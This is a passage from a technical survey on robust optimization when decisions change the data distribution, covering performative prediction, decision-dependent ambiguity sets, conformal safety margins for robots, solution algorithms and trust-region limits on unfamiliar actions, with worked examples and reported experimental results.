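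Progress since 2024 has been uneven. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that quantitative and formal methods could not yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, though it supported further work on them. Dalrymple had meanwhile set up a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, to develop the approach. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

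The programme has since stopped a planned effort to develop specialized AI. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million for that effort to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which has a total budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now concentrates on cybersecurity.

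This change postpones the main use for action-dependent sets. Whether a program meets its specification depends mostly on its code, so a proof may need no estimated probabilities. Power grids and supply chains do involve uncertain effects that vary with the action. However, ARIA cancelled the planned second round of funding for such applications, though it let existing projects finish. Ammann still lists imprecise probabilities, which include sets of distributions, among the kinds of model the tools should eventually support.

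## When people and other agents react to the decision rule

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict. The action here is a decision rule, such as a formula for scoring applicants, and its settings θ correspond to x. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data when rule θ is in use. The centre of an ambiguity set around D(θ) therefore changes with the rule, as demand changes with price.

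The map from decision rules to data depends only on the current rule, so it cannot represent applicants who still use tricks they learned for gaming last year's formula.

### Stable and optimal rules

A rule is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data it induces, so retraining on those data returns the same rule. It is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower expected loss when each rule is evaluated on the data it induces.

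Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable decision can be far from the optimal one. Suppose the shop from earlier sections sells 190 − 10p units at a price of p euros and may charge up to 15 euros. If it treats the latest demand as fixed, its best response is always to charge 15 euros, so that price is stable. At 15 euros the shop sells 40 units and earns 600 euros, while the optimal price, 9.50 euros, would earn about 902.

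Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the two rules are closer. In one version, a rule predicts that members of a group will default with probability 0.5 + θ, while the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Before any rule is in use, 70% default, so the first rule predicts 70%. Using it raises the rate to 74%, retraining raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. The "optimal" rule, which minimizes only the loss of whoever deploys it (here, squared error), predicts 83%, although only 77% then default. Predicting too high a rate reduces the error because it makes default more certain, and so easier to predict.

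Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues call a map ε-sensitive if

Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖.

Qu and colleagues make this kind of Lipschitz assumption about prices. Retraining converges to a stable rule if ε is small enough and the loss is smooth and strongly convex in θ (its curvature never falls below some positive value). Under similar conditions, stable and optimal rules lie close together. The shop's revenue lacks this curvature because it is linear in price for a given demand.

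Stable rules are also easier to recognize. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that checking stability requires data from only one rule, whereas checking optimality requires comparing all rules, each on the data it produces. The bank sees data only from rules it has deployed, so it needs a model of the map from rules to data to judge the others. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, fit such a model to data from randomly chosen rules and pick the rule that performs best under the model. That rule's loss exceeds the optimal rule's by at most twice the sum of two errors, one from using the wrong form of model and one from limited data. Both errors are maxima over all rules, so a bad prediction for a single untried rule can make the bound useless.

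### One radius for every rule

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, guard against errors in the map with an ambiguity set. They start from a nominal map D and consider every map D̃ with

KL(D̃(θ)‖D(θ)) ≤ ρ for every rule θ.

The robust rule has the lowest worst-case loss over these maps. A dual formula reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number μ:

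worst-case loss of θ = min over μ ≥ 0 of [ μ × ln E(exp(loss/μ)) + μρ ],

where the expectation is under D(θ). The exponential gives extra weight to high losses, more so when μ is small.

In their toy example the loss is θz, and z follows a normal distribution with mean f(θ) and variance σ². The bracket then equals θf(θ) + θ²σ²/(2μ) + μρ, which is smallest at μ = σ|θ|/√(2ρ). Substituting this value gives

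worst-case loss = θf(θ) + √(2ρσ²) × |θ|.

The penalty is √(2ρ) times σ|θ|, the standard deviation of the loss. It does not depend on how far θ is from any rule already in use.

Xue and Sun compare the robust rule with the ordinary one, which minimizes the nominal loss. For losses between 0 and B, the ordinary rule's true loss exceeds that of the truly optimal rule by at most

√2 × B × √(largest KL divergence of the true map from the nominal one, over all rules).

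Their bound for the robust rule is √(ρV) plus smaller terms, where V is the variance, under the nominal map, of the loss at the truly optimal rule. The bound requires the ambiguity set to contain the truth at the rule the method chooses.

The constant in this second bound is too small. The toy example already has a 2 under the root, and the proof treats the nominal loss of the optimal rule as its true loss. Suppose the chosen and optimal rules have equal nominal losses and equal spreads. The true loss may be √(2ρV) above the nominal loss for the chosen rule and √(2ρV) below it for the optimal rule, so the leading term should be 2√(2ρV), provided that the set contains the truth at the optimal rule too. The advantage that Xue and Sun claim still holds after this correction. As with the guarantees for distance-based radii, bad predictions for other rules do no harm as long as the set contains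 the truth at the chosen rule.

Xue and Sun's experiments use a public credit dataset with simulated reactions. Applicants shift the three features under their control in proportion to each feature's weight in the rule. The nominal map assumes a reaction strength of 0.5, while the true strength varies. The robust rule improved the worst result most when the range of true strengths was wide. With a radius of ρ = 0.04, it also had a lower balanced error rate (the average of the error rates for defaulters and non-defaulters) than the ordinary rule at every strength from 0 to 1. But a large ρ gave worse results than no robustness. To choose ρ, Xue and Sun list the maps they consider possible and take the smallest radius that covers all of them at the rule that radius produces.

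A second experiment is closer to the problem of unfamiliar actions. Data from three rules showed how applicants react to the weights on two of nine features, and the nominal map assumed no reaction to the weights on the other seven. The robust method, in a version that fixes μ instead of ρ, had a better worst case when the true reaction to those seven was moderate or strong, but it did worse when the nominal map was right.

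The third experiment used synthetic data in which 20% of people belong to a minority. Robustness narrowed the gap in loss between the two groups but made results somewhat worse for the population as a whole. The planner can derive a sufficient radius here, because the distribution of a group that makes up a fifth of the population has a KL divergence of at most −ln(0.2), or about 1.6, from the distribution of the whole population. Xue and Sun warn that such a radius may be too conservative.

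### A radius that grows away from tried rules

Xue and Sun do not let the radius ρ vary with the decision rule θ, but their dual formula holds for each rule separately, so it also works with a radius ρ(θ). Letting the radius vary can have a large effect on which rule is chosen.

Suppose a seller brings an amount y to market, which lowers the average price to 1 − y. This is the toy example with θ = −y. If the price has a standard deviation of 0.2, a fixed radius of ρ = 0.5 allows the average price to be 0.2 lower than predicted, whatever the amount. Now suppose the seller has sold 0.8 units many times and never any other amount. A more suitable set would allow no error in the average price at 0.8 and, at other amounts, an error of, say, half the distance from 0.8.

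| Amount sold | Predicted revenue | Worst case, fixed radius | Worst case, growing radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

Without robustness, the seller chooses 0.5. The fixed radius lowers the choice to 0.4, further from the only amount with data, because revenue varies less when the seller sells less. The growing radius raises it to 0.6, closer to the amount with data.

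For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². So if the possible error in the mean grows in proportion to distance, ρ(θ) must grow with the square of the distance. In the first credit experiment, the base data describe applicants who face no rule, and by Xue and Sun's approximation, doubling every weight in the rule quadruples the divergence between the true and nominal maps. A single ρ is then too wide for mild rules or too narrow for harsh ones.

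Xue and Sun alternate between finding the best θ for a given μ and the best μ for a given θ. When the radius depends on θ, the only change needed is to keep the term μρ(θ) in the first step, which the term μρ does not affect when the radius is fixed. Even with a growing radius, KL sets still exclude any reaction that has zero probability under the nominal map.

### Repeated robust retraining

*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible set. The reference distribution for a rule consists of scenarios, each with a probability and a surrounding region in which the actual outcome may fall. The set also groups scenarios into events and limits the average outcome within each event. Because outcomes can differ from the recorded scenarios, the set can include reactions that nobody has recorded. A Wasserstein ball of radius τ is a special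 case.

Their algorithm collects data under the current rule, builds the set around those data, deploys the rule with the lowest worst-case loss over that set, and repeats. The convergence theorem covers sets whose worst-case loss equals the nominal loss plus a convex penalty on θ. Let γ and m be the minimum curvatures of the loss and the penalty, and let β limit how fast the gradient of the loss changes. If the reference map is ε-sensitive, each round multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most

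εβ / (γ + m).

Retraining therefore converges if ε < (γ + m)/β. With β = 1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the factor is 3 without a penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence. A penalty with m = 0.5 reduces the factor to 0.5, and ten rounds then shrink the distance about a thousandfold. For one type of Wasserstein set, m is proportional to τ, so a wider set makes retraining converge faster. The resulting rule is stable rather than optimal, and its worst-case loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2ε²L²/(γ + m), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data.

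In a simulated credit test with 200 training records and 50 repetitions, the robust method converged faster than ordinary retraining. It predicted better on new data when applicants reacted strongly, but had little advantage when they reacted weakly. Neither method converged when reactions were very strong.

Retraining can converge even if the set does not contain the true distribution, because the penalty steadies retraining by holding the rule's weights near zero. Each set is also centred on data from the previous rule. If the new rule lies a distance Δ from the old one, the true distribution may have moved by εΔ. A set of radius τ is then sure to contain it only if τ exceeds εΔ plus the sampling error. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) likewise centres its set on data from the deployed rule and looks for a stable point.

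### When the safety margin changes behaviour

The same circularity affects robots that move among people or other robots. A robot can predict where the others will go and keep a margin around each prediction. Conformal prediction, which Guo used to calibrate radii, can set this margin from the largest prediction error in each past encounter. With 250 encounters and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the margin is the 226th smallest of these 250 errors. As before, the guarantee covers only new encounters from the same source.

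When a robot uses the margin to keep more distance, it takes different paths and the others respond to those paths, so the old errors no longer describe the new encounters. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, therefore recalibrate the margin repeatedly. They run the robot with its current margin, record new encounters and calculate a new margin from them. They then adjust the current margin most of the way to the new value, and repeat the process until the margin nearly stops changing.

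Convergence is proven if the product of two Lipschitz constants is below 1. One limits how much behaviour shifts when the margin changes, and the other limits how much the calculated margin changes when behaviour shifts. The probability guarantee applies only at the fixed point, where recalculating the margin from the behaviour it induces gives the same margin.

Binny and Dixit argue that the second constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but a small change in the prediction errors can make the margin jump. Suppose the error is 0 in 90% of encounters and 1 metre in the other 10%, so the 90% margin is 0. If the error rises from 0 to 1 metre in one encounter in a thousand, the distribution of errors moves by a Wasserstein distance of only a millimetre, but the margin rises to 1 metre.

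The simulations compare the methods with equal amounts of data. In the tests with two agents, one agent used a margin, and up to 15% of errors were allowed to exceed it. In the tests with three agents, all three used margins, and the limit was 10%. A run was successful if the robot reached its goal in time without a collision.

| Method | Two agents: collisions | Errors beyond margin | Success | Three agents: collisions | Errors beyond margin | Success |
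| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A margin calibrated only once can be too wide or too narrow. With two agents, it was far too wide, and the robots sometimes blocked each other. It was too narrow for three agents, and errors exceeded it four times as often as permitted. Binny and Dixit report an improvement of "up to 9.6%", which is a relative increase, from 88.5% to 97.0% success. Recalibration alone did not help the three agents reach their goals more often, and their margins began to change again when the process continued past its stopping point.

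The margin was also unreliable in the early rounds. With three agents and a retrained predictor, 71% of errors exceeded it in the first round and 27% in the second. These failures are harmless in a simulator, but a car driving among pedestrians needs a valid margin from the start.

### A guarantee for every update

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a term for the reaction that the next plan may cause:

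next margin = calibrated margin + β × (distance between the next plan and the last one).

Here β limits how much the others' paths can change per unit change in the robot's plan. This is a working example of a radius that grows as the plan moves further from those already tried.

The next plan depends on the next margin, so the planner has to solve for both together. Suppose each metre of change in the margin can shift the others' paths by at most κ = 0.5 metres. If the current margin is 2 metres and the new data require only 1, the next margin r must satisfy r = 1 + 0.5 × (2 − r), which gives 1.33 metres. If the data again require 1 metre, the following margin is 1.11 metres. The margin narrows gradually, and with high probability over the calibration data, every margin meets the safety target. The first margin must already be safe, so it usually has to be very wide. The formula requires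 κ < 1, and the convergence proof requires κ < 1/3.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with a 90% coverage target, the margin shrank and levelled off at about 0.78 while coverage stayed on target. When the planner recalibrated without the extra term, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds. In a second simulation, with six drones, the margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five updates, although κ was 0.6. All the methods tested there avoided every collision. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training and reacted little to the changes, so this test provides little evidence about whether the extra term is needed.

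Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the guarantee for every update to teams with different kinds of robots. Because robots on the same mission influence one another, the method combines their errors into one score for each kind of robot. Five robots of the same kind on a mission therefore supply one data point instead of five. To be 95% confident that at most 10% of future missions will exceed the margin, the team needs at least 29 missions for each update.

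These guarantees depend on β, the limit on how strongly others react. The planner can estimate β from data, but as with the Lipschitz constant for prices, data cannot confirm that the estimate is high enough. Engineers who design a whole team of robots can derive β from the robots' controllers, but for pedestrians or loan applicants, the planner has to assume it.

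## Solving the problem, and the measured benefit

If the ambiguity set is the same for every action and the cost is convex in the action x, the worst-case cost is also convex, because each distribution gives an expected cost that is convex in x and the maximum of convex functions is convex. A search that can no longer improve by small steps has then found the best action. With a decision-dependent set P(x), the maximum is taken over different distributions as x changes, and the worst-case cost is usually no longer convex.

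### A two-scenario example

Suppose a road closes on 10% of days, and a closure delays a firm's load by 10 hours. The firm can send the truck x hours early, for any x from 0 to 10. Each hour early costs 0.08 units in wages and reduces any delay by one hour, and each remaining hour of delay costs 1 unit. The records cover only the usual departure time, so let the total variation radius grow with x, as 0.04x. The total cost is h₀ = 0.08x if the road is open and h₁ = 0.08x + 10 − x if it closes.

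For a given x, the worst case solves a linear program in the probabilities p₀ and p₁ of the two scenarios:

maximize p₀h₀ + p₁h₁ subject to p₀ + p₁ = 1, p₁ ≤ 0.1 + 0.04x, and p₀, p₁ ≥ 0.

(The radius also sets a lower limit on p₁, which has no effect because a closure is never the cheaper outcome.)

The firm has to minimize over x a quantity that is itself a maximum. Linear-programming duality replaces the inner maximum with a minimum. It introduces a multiplier η for the first constraint and λ for the second:

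minimize η + λ(0.1 + 0.04x) subject to η ≥ h₀, η + λ ≥ h₁, and λ ≥ 0.

Any η and λ that meet these conditions give an upper bound on the worst-case cost, because

p₀h₀ + p₁h₁ ≤ p₀η + p₁(η + λ) = η + λp₁ ≤ η + λ(0.1 + 0.04x).

The lowest such bound equals the worst-case cost. In this example, that bound has η = h₀ and λ = 10 − x, the extra cost of a closure.

The firm can now choose x, η and λ in a single minimization. If the limit on p₁ were fixed at 0.1, this would be a linear program. With the limit 0.1 + 0.04x, the objective contains the product of λ and x, which is not convex. The product is 0 at both (λ, x) = (0, 10) and (10, 0), but it is 25 halfway between them.

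Substituting the best η and λ gives a worst-case cost of 1 + 0.38x − 0.04x².

| Hours early | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case cost, closure limit fixed at 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Worst-case cost, closure limit 0.1 + 0.04x | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

With the fixed limit, a search that starts at the usual departure time moves steadily towards 10 hours. With the growing limit, it stops at once, because leaving slightly early raises the worst-case cost. An algorithm has to examine the whole range to find the better action at the other end. This is easy for one decision, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Luo and Mehrotra cite a proof by Nohadani and Sharma that a related class of robust linear programs is NP-hard even when the limits depend linearly on the decision.

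Stopping at a poor action does not invalidate the guarantee. Every permitted pair of η and λ gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost, so if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the firm's average cost from leaving at the usual time is still at most 1. The only drawback is that another action might have had a lower worst-case cost.

### Radii that keep the problem easy

The difficulty disappears if λ takes the same value for every action. For a Wasserstein set of radius ε(x) around N recorded outcomes ξ₁, …, ξ_N, the dual of Luo and Mehrotra is

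minimize (v₁ + … + v_N)/N + λ × ε(x)

subject to h(x, s) ≤ vᵢ + λ × (distance from s to ξᵢ) for every possible outcome s and every i.

Suppose the cost has the same Lipschitz constant L for every action and keeps rising at that rate as outcomes become more extreme. Then λ = L, with vᵢ = h(x, ξᵢ), is the smallest λ that satisfies the constraint, because any smaller value violates it for some distant outcome. The objective becomes the nominal cost plus L × ε(x), the penalty formula from earlier sections. If the nominal cost and ε(x) are both convex, so is the objective.

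The radii in the machine example were convex. Distance from the nearest recorded action is not, because it is zero at each recorded action and positive between them, but the planner can solve one convex problem for each recorded action, using only the distance from that action, and keep the best result. The standard deviation of a Gaussian process levels off away from the data, so it is not convex either, and the planner generally needs a global search. With a short list of actions, the planner can use any radius, because it can calculate each action's worst case separately, as robust value iteration does.

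Two other features can make the problem nonconvex. If the centre of the set moves with x, the nominal cost may not be convex. If the action changes the sensitivity of the cost, the penalty is L(x) × ε(x), which need not be convex even when both factors are. Where the penalty formula is only an upper bound on the worst case, the planner can still minimize it, and the guarantee still holds, although the resulting decision is more cautious than necessary.

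A convex radius is not enough when the multiplier varies. Rahimian and Mehrotra examine this case in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Polyhedral Ambiguity*, for sets on a finite list of scenarios. Let ϑ(x) be a limit that defines the set, such as the radius, and suppose that it is convex and never negative. They use the identity

2λϑ = (λ + ϑ)² − (λ² + ϑ²)

to write the product as the difference of two convex functions. The part with the minus sign makes the problem a concave minimization, in which separate local minima can occur at different corners of the permitted region, as in the departure example.

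### Constraints for every possible outcome

Luo and Mehrotra derive duals for all five of their types of ambiguity set. When the list of scenarios is finite, sets defined by bounds on probabilities and moments, by Wasserstein distance, or by Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance each lead to a finite problem with products like λx. Sets based on the mean and covariance matrix add conditions on whole matrices. For φ-divergences, they give two versions, one of which has infinitely many constraints.

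If outcomes can take any value in a range, the Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov problems also have infinitely many constraints. Such a problem is called a semi-infinite program, because the number of variables remains finite. A cutting-surface algorithm solves it by adding constraints as they are needed:

1. Find the best action and multipliers using a finite list of outcomes.
2. Search all possible outcomes for the one that violates its constraint most.
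3. If the violation is below half the chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise add that outcome to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose the list starts with the recorded delays of 0 and 10 hours, and the Wasserstein radius is 0.5 hours. The road's worst-case cost is then 1.5, so the firm prefers the road to rail, which costs 2. The search in step 2 finds a landslide that would cause a 100-hour delay and cost 300 units. Moving probability from a 10-hour delay to the landslide adds 290 units of cost for 90 hours of distance, or about 3.2 units per hour. The road's worst-case cost rises to about 2.6, so the firm switches to rail.

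The algorithm finishes in finitely many rounds if the variables and outcomes lie in closed, bounded regions and the constraints are continuous. Unlike a search over actions, it is dangerous to stop early, because a missing outcome can make an action look safer than it is. Step 1 also requires solving a usually nonconvex problem to global optimality. Luo and Mehrotra leave faster algorithms to later work.

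### Yes-or-no decisions over several stages

The products are easier to handle when each decision is a yes or a no, such as whether to open a warehouse. Let x be 0 or 1, and suppose the planner knows that λ lies between 0 and some number M. A new variable z can then replace the product λx, with four linear constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≤ λ, z ≤ Mx, and z ≥ λ − M(1 − x).

The linear constraints force z to be 0 if x = 0 and to equal λ if x = 1, so this replacement, known as a McCormick envelope, is exact. The problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist, though the number of possible combinations still doubles with each added decision.

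Yu and Shen use this method for their multistage problems, with an algorithm that alternates between a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass chooses actions stage by stage, using current estimates of future costs. The backward pass starts from the last stage and improves those estimates by adding linear lower bounds. On small two-stage problems, the results matched those from checking every possible decision.

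Yu and Shen's larger tests, on where to open warehouses, had 10 sites and 20 customers. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of scenarios and stages, but exponentially with the number of sites and customers. The problems always took longer to solve than with a decision-independent set. For sets that limit the mean and covariance matrix jointly, no available solver handled the problem directly, so they calculated lower and upper bounds on the best value. The bounds were within 4% of each other on problems with three sites and six customers.

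The decision-dependent model always predicted a higher profit than the other model, but this gap does not measure the value of its decisions. With a budget for one site, it predicted a profit of 163,907, about 12% more than the other model's 146,535, yet both models opened the same site. Its prediction was higher because only it assumes that opening a site increases demand. With larger budgets the models chose different sites, but Yu and Shen did not compare those choices under a common demand distribution.

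In their tests with only 10 or 20 demand scenarios, the ambiguity set was sometimes empty because no probabilities on the list satisfied all the limits. The maximum over an empty set is minus infinity, so an optimizer would select an action with an empty set over any other. A set defined by distance from a nominal distribution on the same list is never empty, because it always contains that distribution. For other kinds of set, the planner has to explicitly exclude actions that make the set empty.

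### Comparing fixed and decision-dependent sets

In *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, Rahimian and Mehrotra test whether decision dependence is worth the extra computation, using the pricing and facility location problems from the first section. The shop sets prices and orders stock before it knows demand, while the company opens its sites first and supplies customers once it knows demand.

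Both problems use a polyhedral set, meaning that the probabilities of a finite list of scenarios must satisfy linear constraints. In the experiments, these constraints keep the mean and the average square of each demand within fixed percentages of predicted values. The predictions depend on the prices or open sites in one model but not in the other.

The pricing problem is nonconvex even for a known distribution, because its cost includes the price times the number of unsold items. Rahimian and Mehrotra solve it with a cutting-plane algorithm:

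1. Choose an action and multipliers using a lower estimate of each scenario's contribution to the objective.
2. Calculate the true contributions at that point.
3. Where an estimate is too low, derive linear bounds that hold for different cases, such as prices above or below the current one. Combine them into one linear inequality that is valid in every case, and add it to the problem.
4. Repeat until the lower and upper bounds on the best value are close enough.

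They prove that this takes finitely many rounds for any tolerance, provided a solver can find a near-optimal global solution in step 1, which still contains the products of multipliers and decisions. In the site problem, simpler cuts are enough because each scenario's cost is convex.

The algorithm solved every pricing problem with two or three products and 500 to 5,000 scenarios within an hour. Average times ranged from 17 seconds to about 25 minutes. A commercial solver given the whole problem at once failed on every run with three products and 5,000 scenarios. Problems with decision-independent sets took less than a minute on average, and the reported runtime ratio for medium and large problems was 2 to 25.

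For the site problem, the reported ratio was 2 to 12. The table gives average times in seconds for problems with 500 scenarios and a four-hour limit.

| Sites and customers | Dependent set, cutting planes | Dependent set, solver alone | Fixed set, cutting planes | Fixed set, solver alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 20 | 259 | 201 | 78 | 5.5 |
| 15 and 30 | 1,339 | 1,059 | 221 | 25 |
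| 20 and 40 | 7,540 | none solved | 765 | 69 |

The ratios ranging from 2 to 12 compare cutting-plane times, but a planner with a fixed set would use the solver alone, which is much faster. Comparing the fastest method for each type of set gives ratios ranging from about 30 to 280 across the site problems.

### How much the decisions improved

Rahimian and Mehrotra compared the models' decisions on a pricing problem with three products and a site problem in which the company opens 5 of 10 sites for 20 customers. They gave each model 100 demand scenarios and repeated the comparison with 25 sets of training data. They varied how strongly demand depended on the decision, how much it fluctuated and how wide the ambiguity sets were.

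Decision-dependent sets lowered average costs on new data by up to 11% in the pricing problem and up to 7% in the site problem. In the pricing problem, they also reduced disappointment after the decision, defined here as the cost on new data minus the predicted worst-case cost, by up to 65%. The plots show the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the difference, so if these percentages come from the plots, the typical gains are smaller.

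Average disappointment was positive for both models, so at least some of the sets must have missed the true distribution.

The gain grew as average demand depended more strongly on the decision. In the pricing problem, the gain hardly changed when the spread of demand depended more strongly on prices. In the site problem, wider limits on the spread tended to reduce the gain, because both models then made similarly cautious choices. Most of the benefit therefore came from predicting how the decision shifts average demand, which the model does through the set's centre.

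The design of the experiments favoured the decision-dependent model. New demand followed this model's formulas and coefficients, while the other model assumed no dependence on the decision. A real shop would have to estimate the coefficients and could get them wrong. In the site problem, Rahimian and Mehrotra also made remote sites more attractive to customers, because otherwise the two models would have tended to choose the same locations.

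The simulated shop is also unusual. Raising one product's price reduces demand for that product but increases demand for each of the others by several times as much, so raising all prices increases demand for everything. The shop can afford at most 10 items, while average demand is at least 30, so most demand goes unmet whatever the shop does.

In both problems, the ambiguity set depends on the decision because the decision changes demand, not because data are missing. The models are given a demand formula that is equally accurate at every price, so the 65% reduction does not measure what a planner gains from a radius that grows with distance from the data. To measure that gain, an experiment would have to give the models records from only a few prices and draw demand at the other prices from a curve that is not built into either model.

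## Forbidding unfamiliar actions, and what caution costs

A planner can forbid unfamiliar actions instead of widening the ambiguity set around them. This has the same effect as a radius that stays small within the data and jumps to its maximum at the edge. Researchers in optimization often call the permitted region a trust region. The planner still has to decide where the data end, but no longer has to judge how fast the truth can depart from the model beyond that point.

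### The convex hull of past actions

The convex hull of the recorded actions is the smallest convex region that contains them all. An action x lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if there are weights λ₁, …, λ_N with

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1, and every λᵢ ≥ 0.

With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest recorded value. With several, it also reflects how the variables move together. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a producer choosing a wine's properties to maximize its predicted score. More acidic wines have a lower pH, but an optimizer using a neural network recommended high acidity together with high pH. Separate limits on acidity and pH would not have prevented this.

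Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, tested the hull on a food aid problem. The optimizer looks for the cheapest basket of foods that meets nutritional needs and that a learned model predicts will be palatable enough. A simulator gives the true palatability on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the typical prediction error (the square root of the published mean squared error) on held-out baskets and on 100 baskets the optimizer chose.

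| Model | Held-out baskets | Chosen baskets, no boundary | Chosen baskets, within the hull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Without a boundary, the optimizer found baskets where the boosted trees' error was more than six times its usual level. Restricting the optimizer to the hull removed most of the excess error.

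When the data have gaps, the hull can include unfamiliar actions. Suppose a shop has charged 8 to 10 euros in normal weeks and 18 to 20 euros in the holiday season. The hull contains every price from 8 to 20 euros, so 14 euros counts as familiar, although the nearest recorded price is 4 euros away. With the Lipschitz constant from the earlier pricing example, the radius at 14 euros would be 2 + 12 × 4 = 50 units of demand. Maragno and colleagues suggest sorting the data into clusters and permitting only actions inside the hull of a single cluster. In the food problem, using 50 clusters raised the cost by less than 0.25% on average, and solving the clusters in parallel cut the computing time by 89%.

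The hull can also be too strict, because with many variables most new cases lie outside it, even though models often predict those cases well. Maragno and colleagues therefore also tested a hull enlarged by a distance ε in every direction. The true palatability of the chosen baskets stayed near the required level up to an ε of about 0.25 and fell beyond that. They could measure this only because the simulator supplied the true scores.

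### Isolation forests

An isolation forest detects outliers using a collection of random decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen variable. A point far from the rest tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a point in a crowd. Shi and colleagues permit an action only if it passes through more than d splits in every tree. The permitted region can exclude holes in the data, because points in sparse areas also tend to be isolated quickly.

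They compared this with other boundaries on seven mathematical functions whose minima are known. They fitted three kinds of model to each of 70 sets of 1,000 noisy points, which gave 210 problems. Without a boundary, the optimizer's choice had a true function value well above the minimum. The table shows how much of this excess each boundary removed on average.

| Boundary | Excess cost removed |
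| --- | --- |
| Isolation forest | 73.0% |
| One-class support vector machine (a learned outlier detector) | 62.1% |
| Distance to the nearest recorded point | 58.2% |
| Distance from the centre of the data, scaled by their spread | 46.2% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% |

Shi and colleagues centred each dataset on the true minimum, which favoured boundaries. They then repeated the test without the points around the minimum. The isolation forest still gave the best result in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model, but the missing data worsened the results. On one function with a minimum of −6.55, a neural network with this boundary reached −6.32 on average with the full data and −3.76 without those points.

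A boundary also cannot correct a model that is wrong inside it. Linear regression explained almost none of the variation in these functions. In the first test, linear regression combined with the isolation forest did worse than repeating the best recorded action on six of the seven functions.

### Halting in unknown states

In sequential problems, a permitted action may lead by chance to a state where every action is unfamiliar. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) therefore builds the boundary between known and unknown state-action pairs into the world model. A pair counts as known if the planner can guarantee that the predicted distribution of the next state lies within a total variation distance α of the true one. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, which the process never leaves. In the main theorem, HALT earns the lowest possible reward at every step, which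 is also the worst outcome that a total variation set of radius 1 could contain.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the starting state is known, a policy's value in this model exceeds its real value by at most

2γα / (1 − γ)².

For α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 1.8 on a scale from −10 to 10. Raising γ to 0.99 makes it 198 on a scale from −100 to 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, because small errors inside the boundary still add up over a long horizon.

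The guarantee also compares the chosen policy with the best one. The possible loss includes the average of 2γ^T / (1 − γ), where T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With γ = 0.9, this term is 11.8 if T is 5 and 0.85 if T is 30.

In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and classed a state-action pair as unknown if any two predictions differed by more than a tuned threshold. This test does not establish the bound α that the theorem requires.

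*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL and MOPO, the reward-penalty method from an earlier section, as similar algorithms that differ mainly in that MOReL uses a hard cut-off and MOPO a graded penalty. In 2020, MOReL averaged 64.4 on the 12 D4RL datasets, against 36.6 for MOPO. But in Qiao and colleagues' 2026 comparison, MOPO scored a total of 769.6, or about 64 per dataset, so the 2020 results don't settle which approach is better. Differences in tuning and in the version of the data may matter more than the choice of approach.

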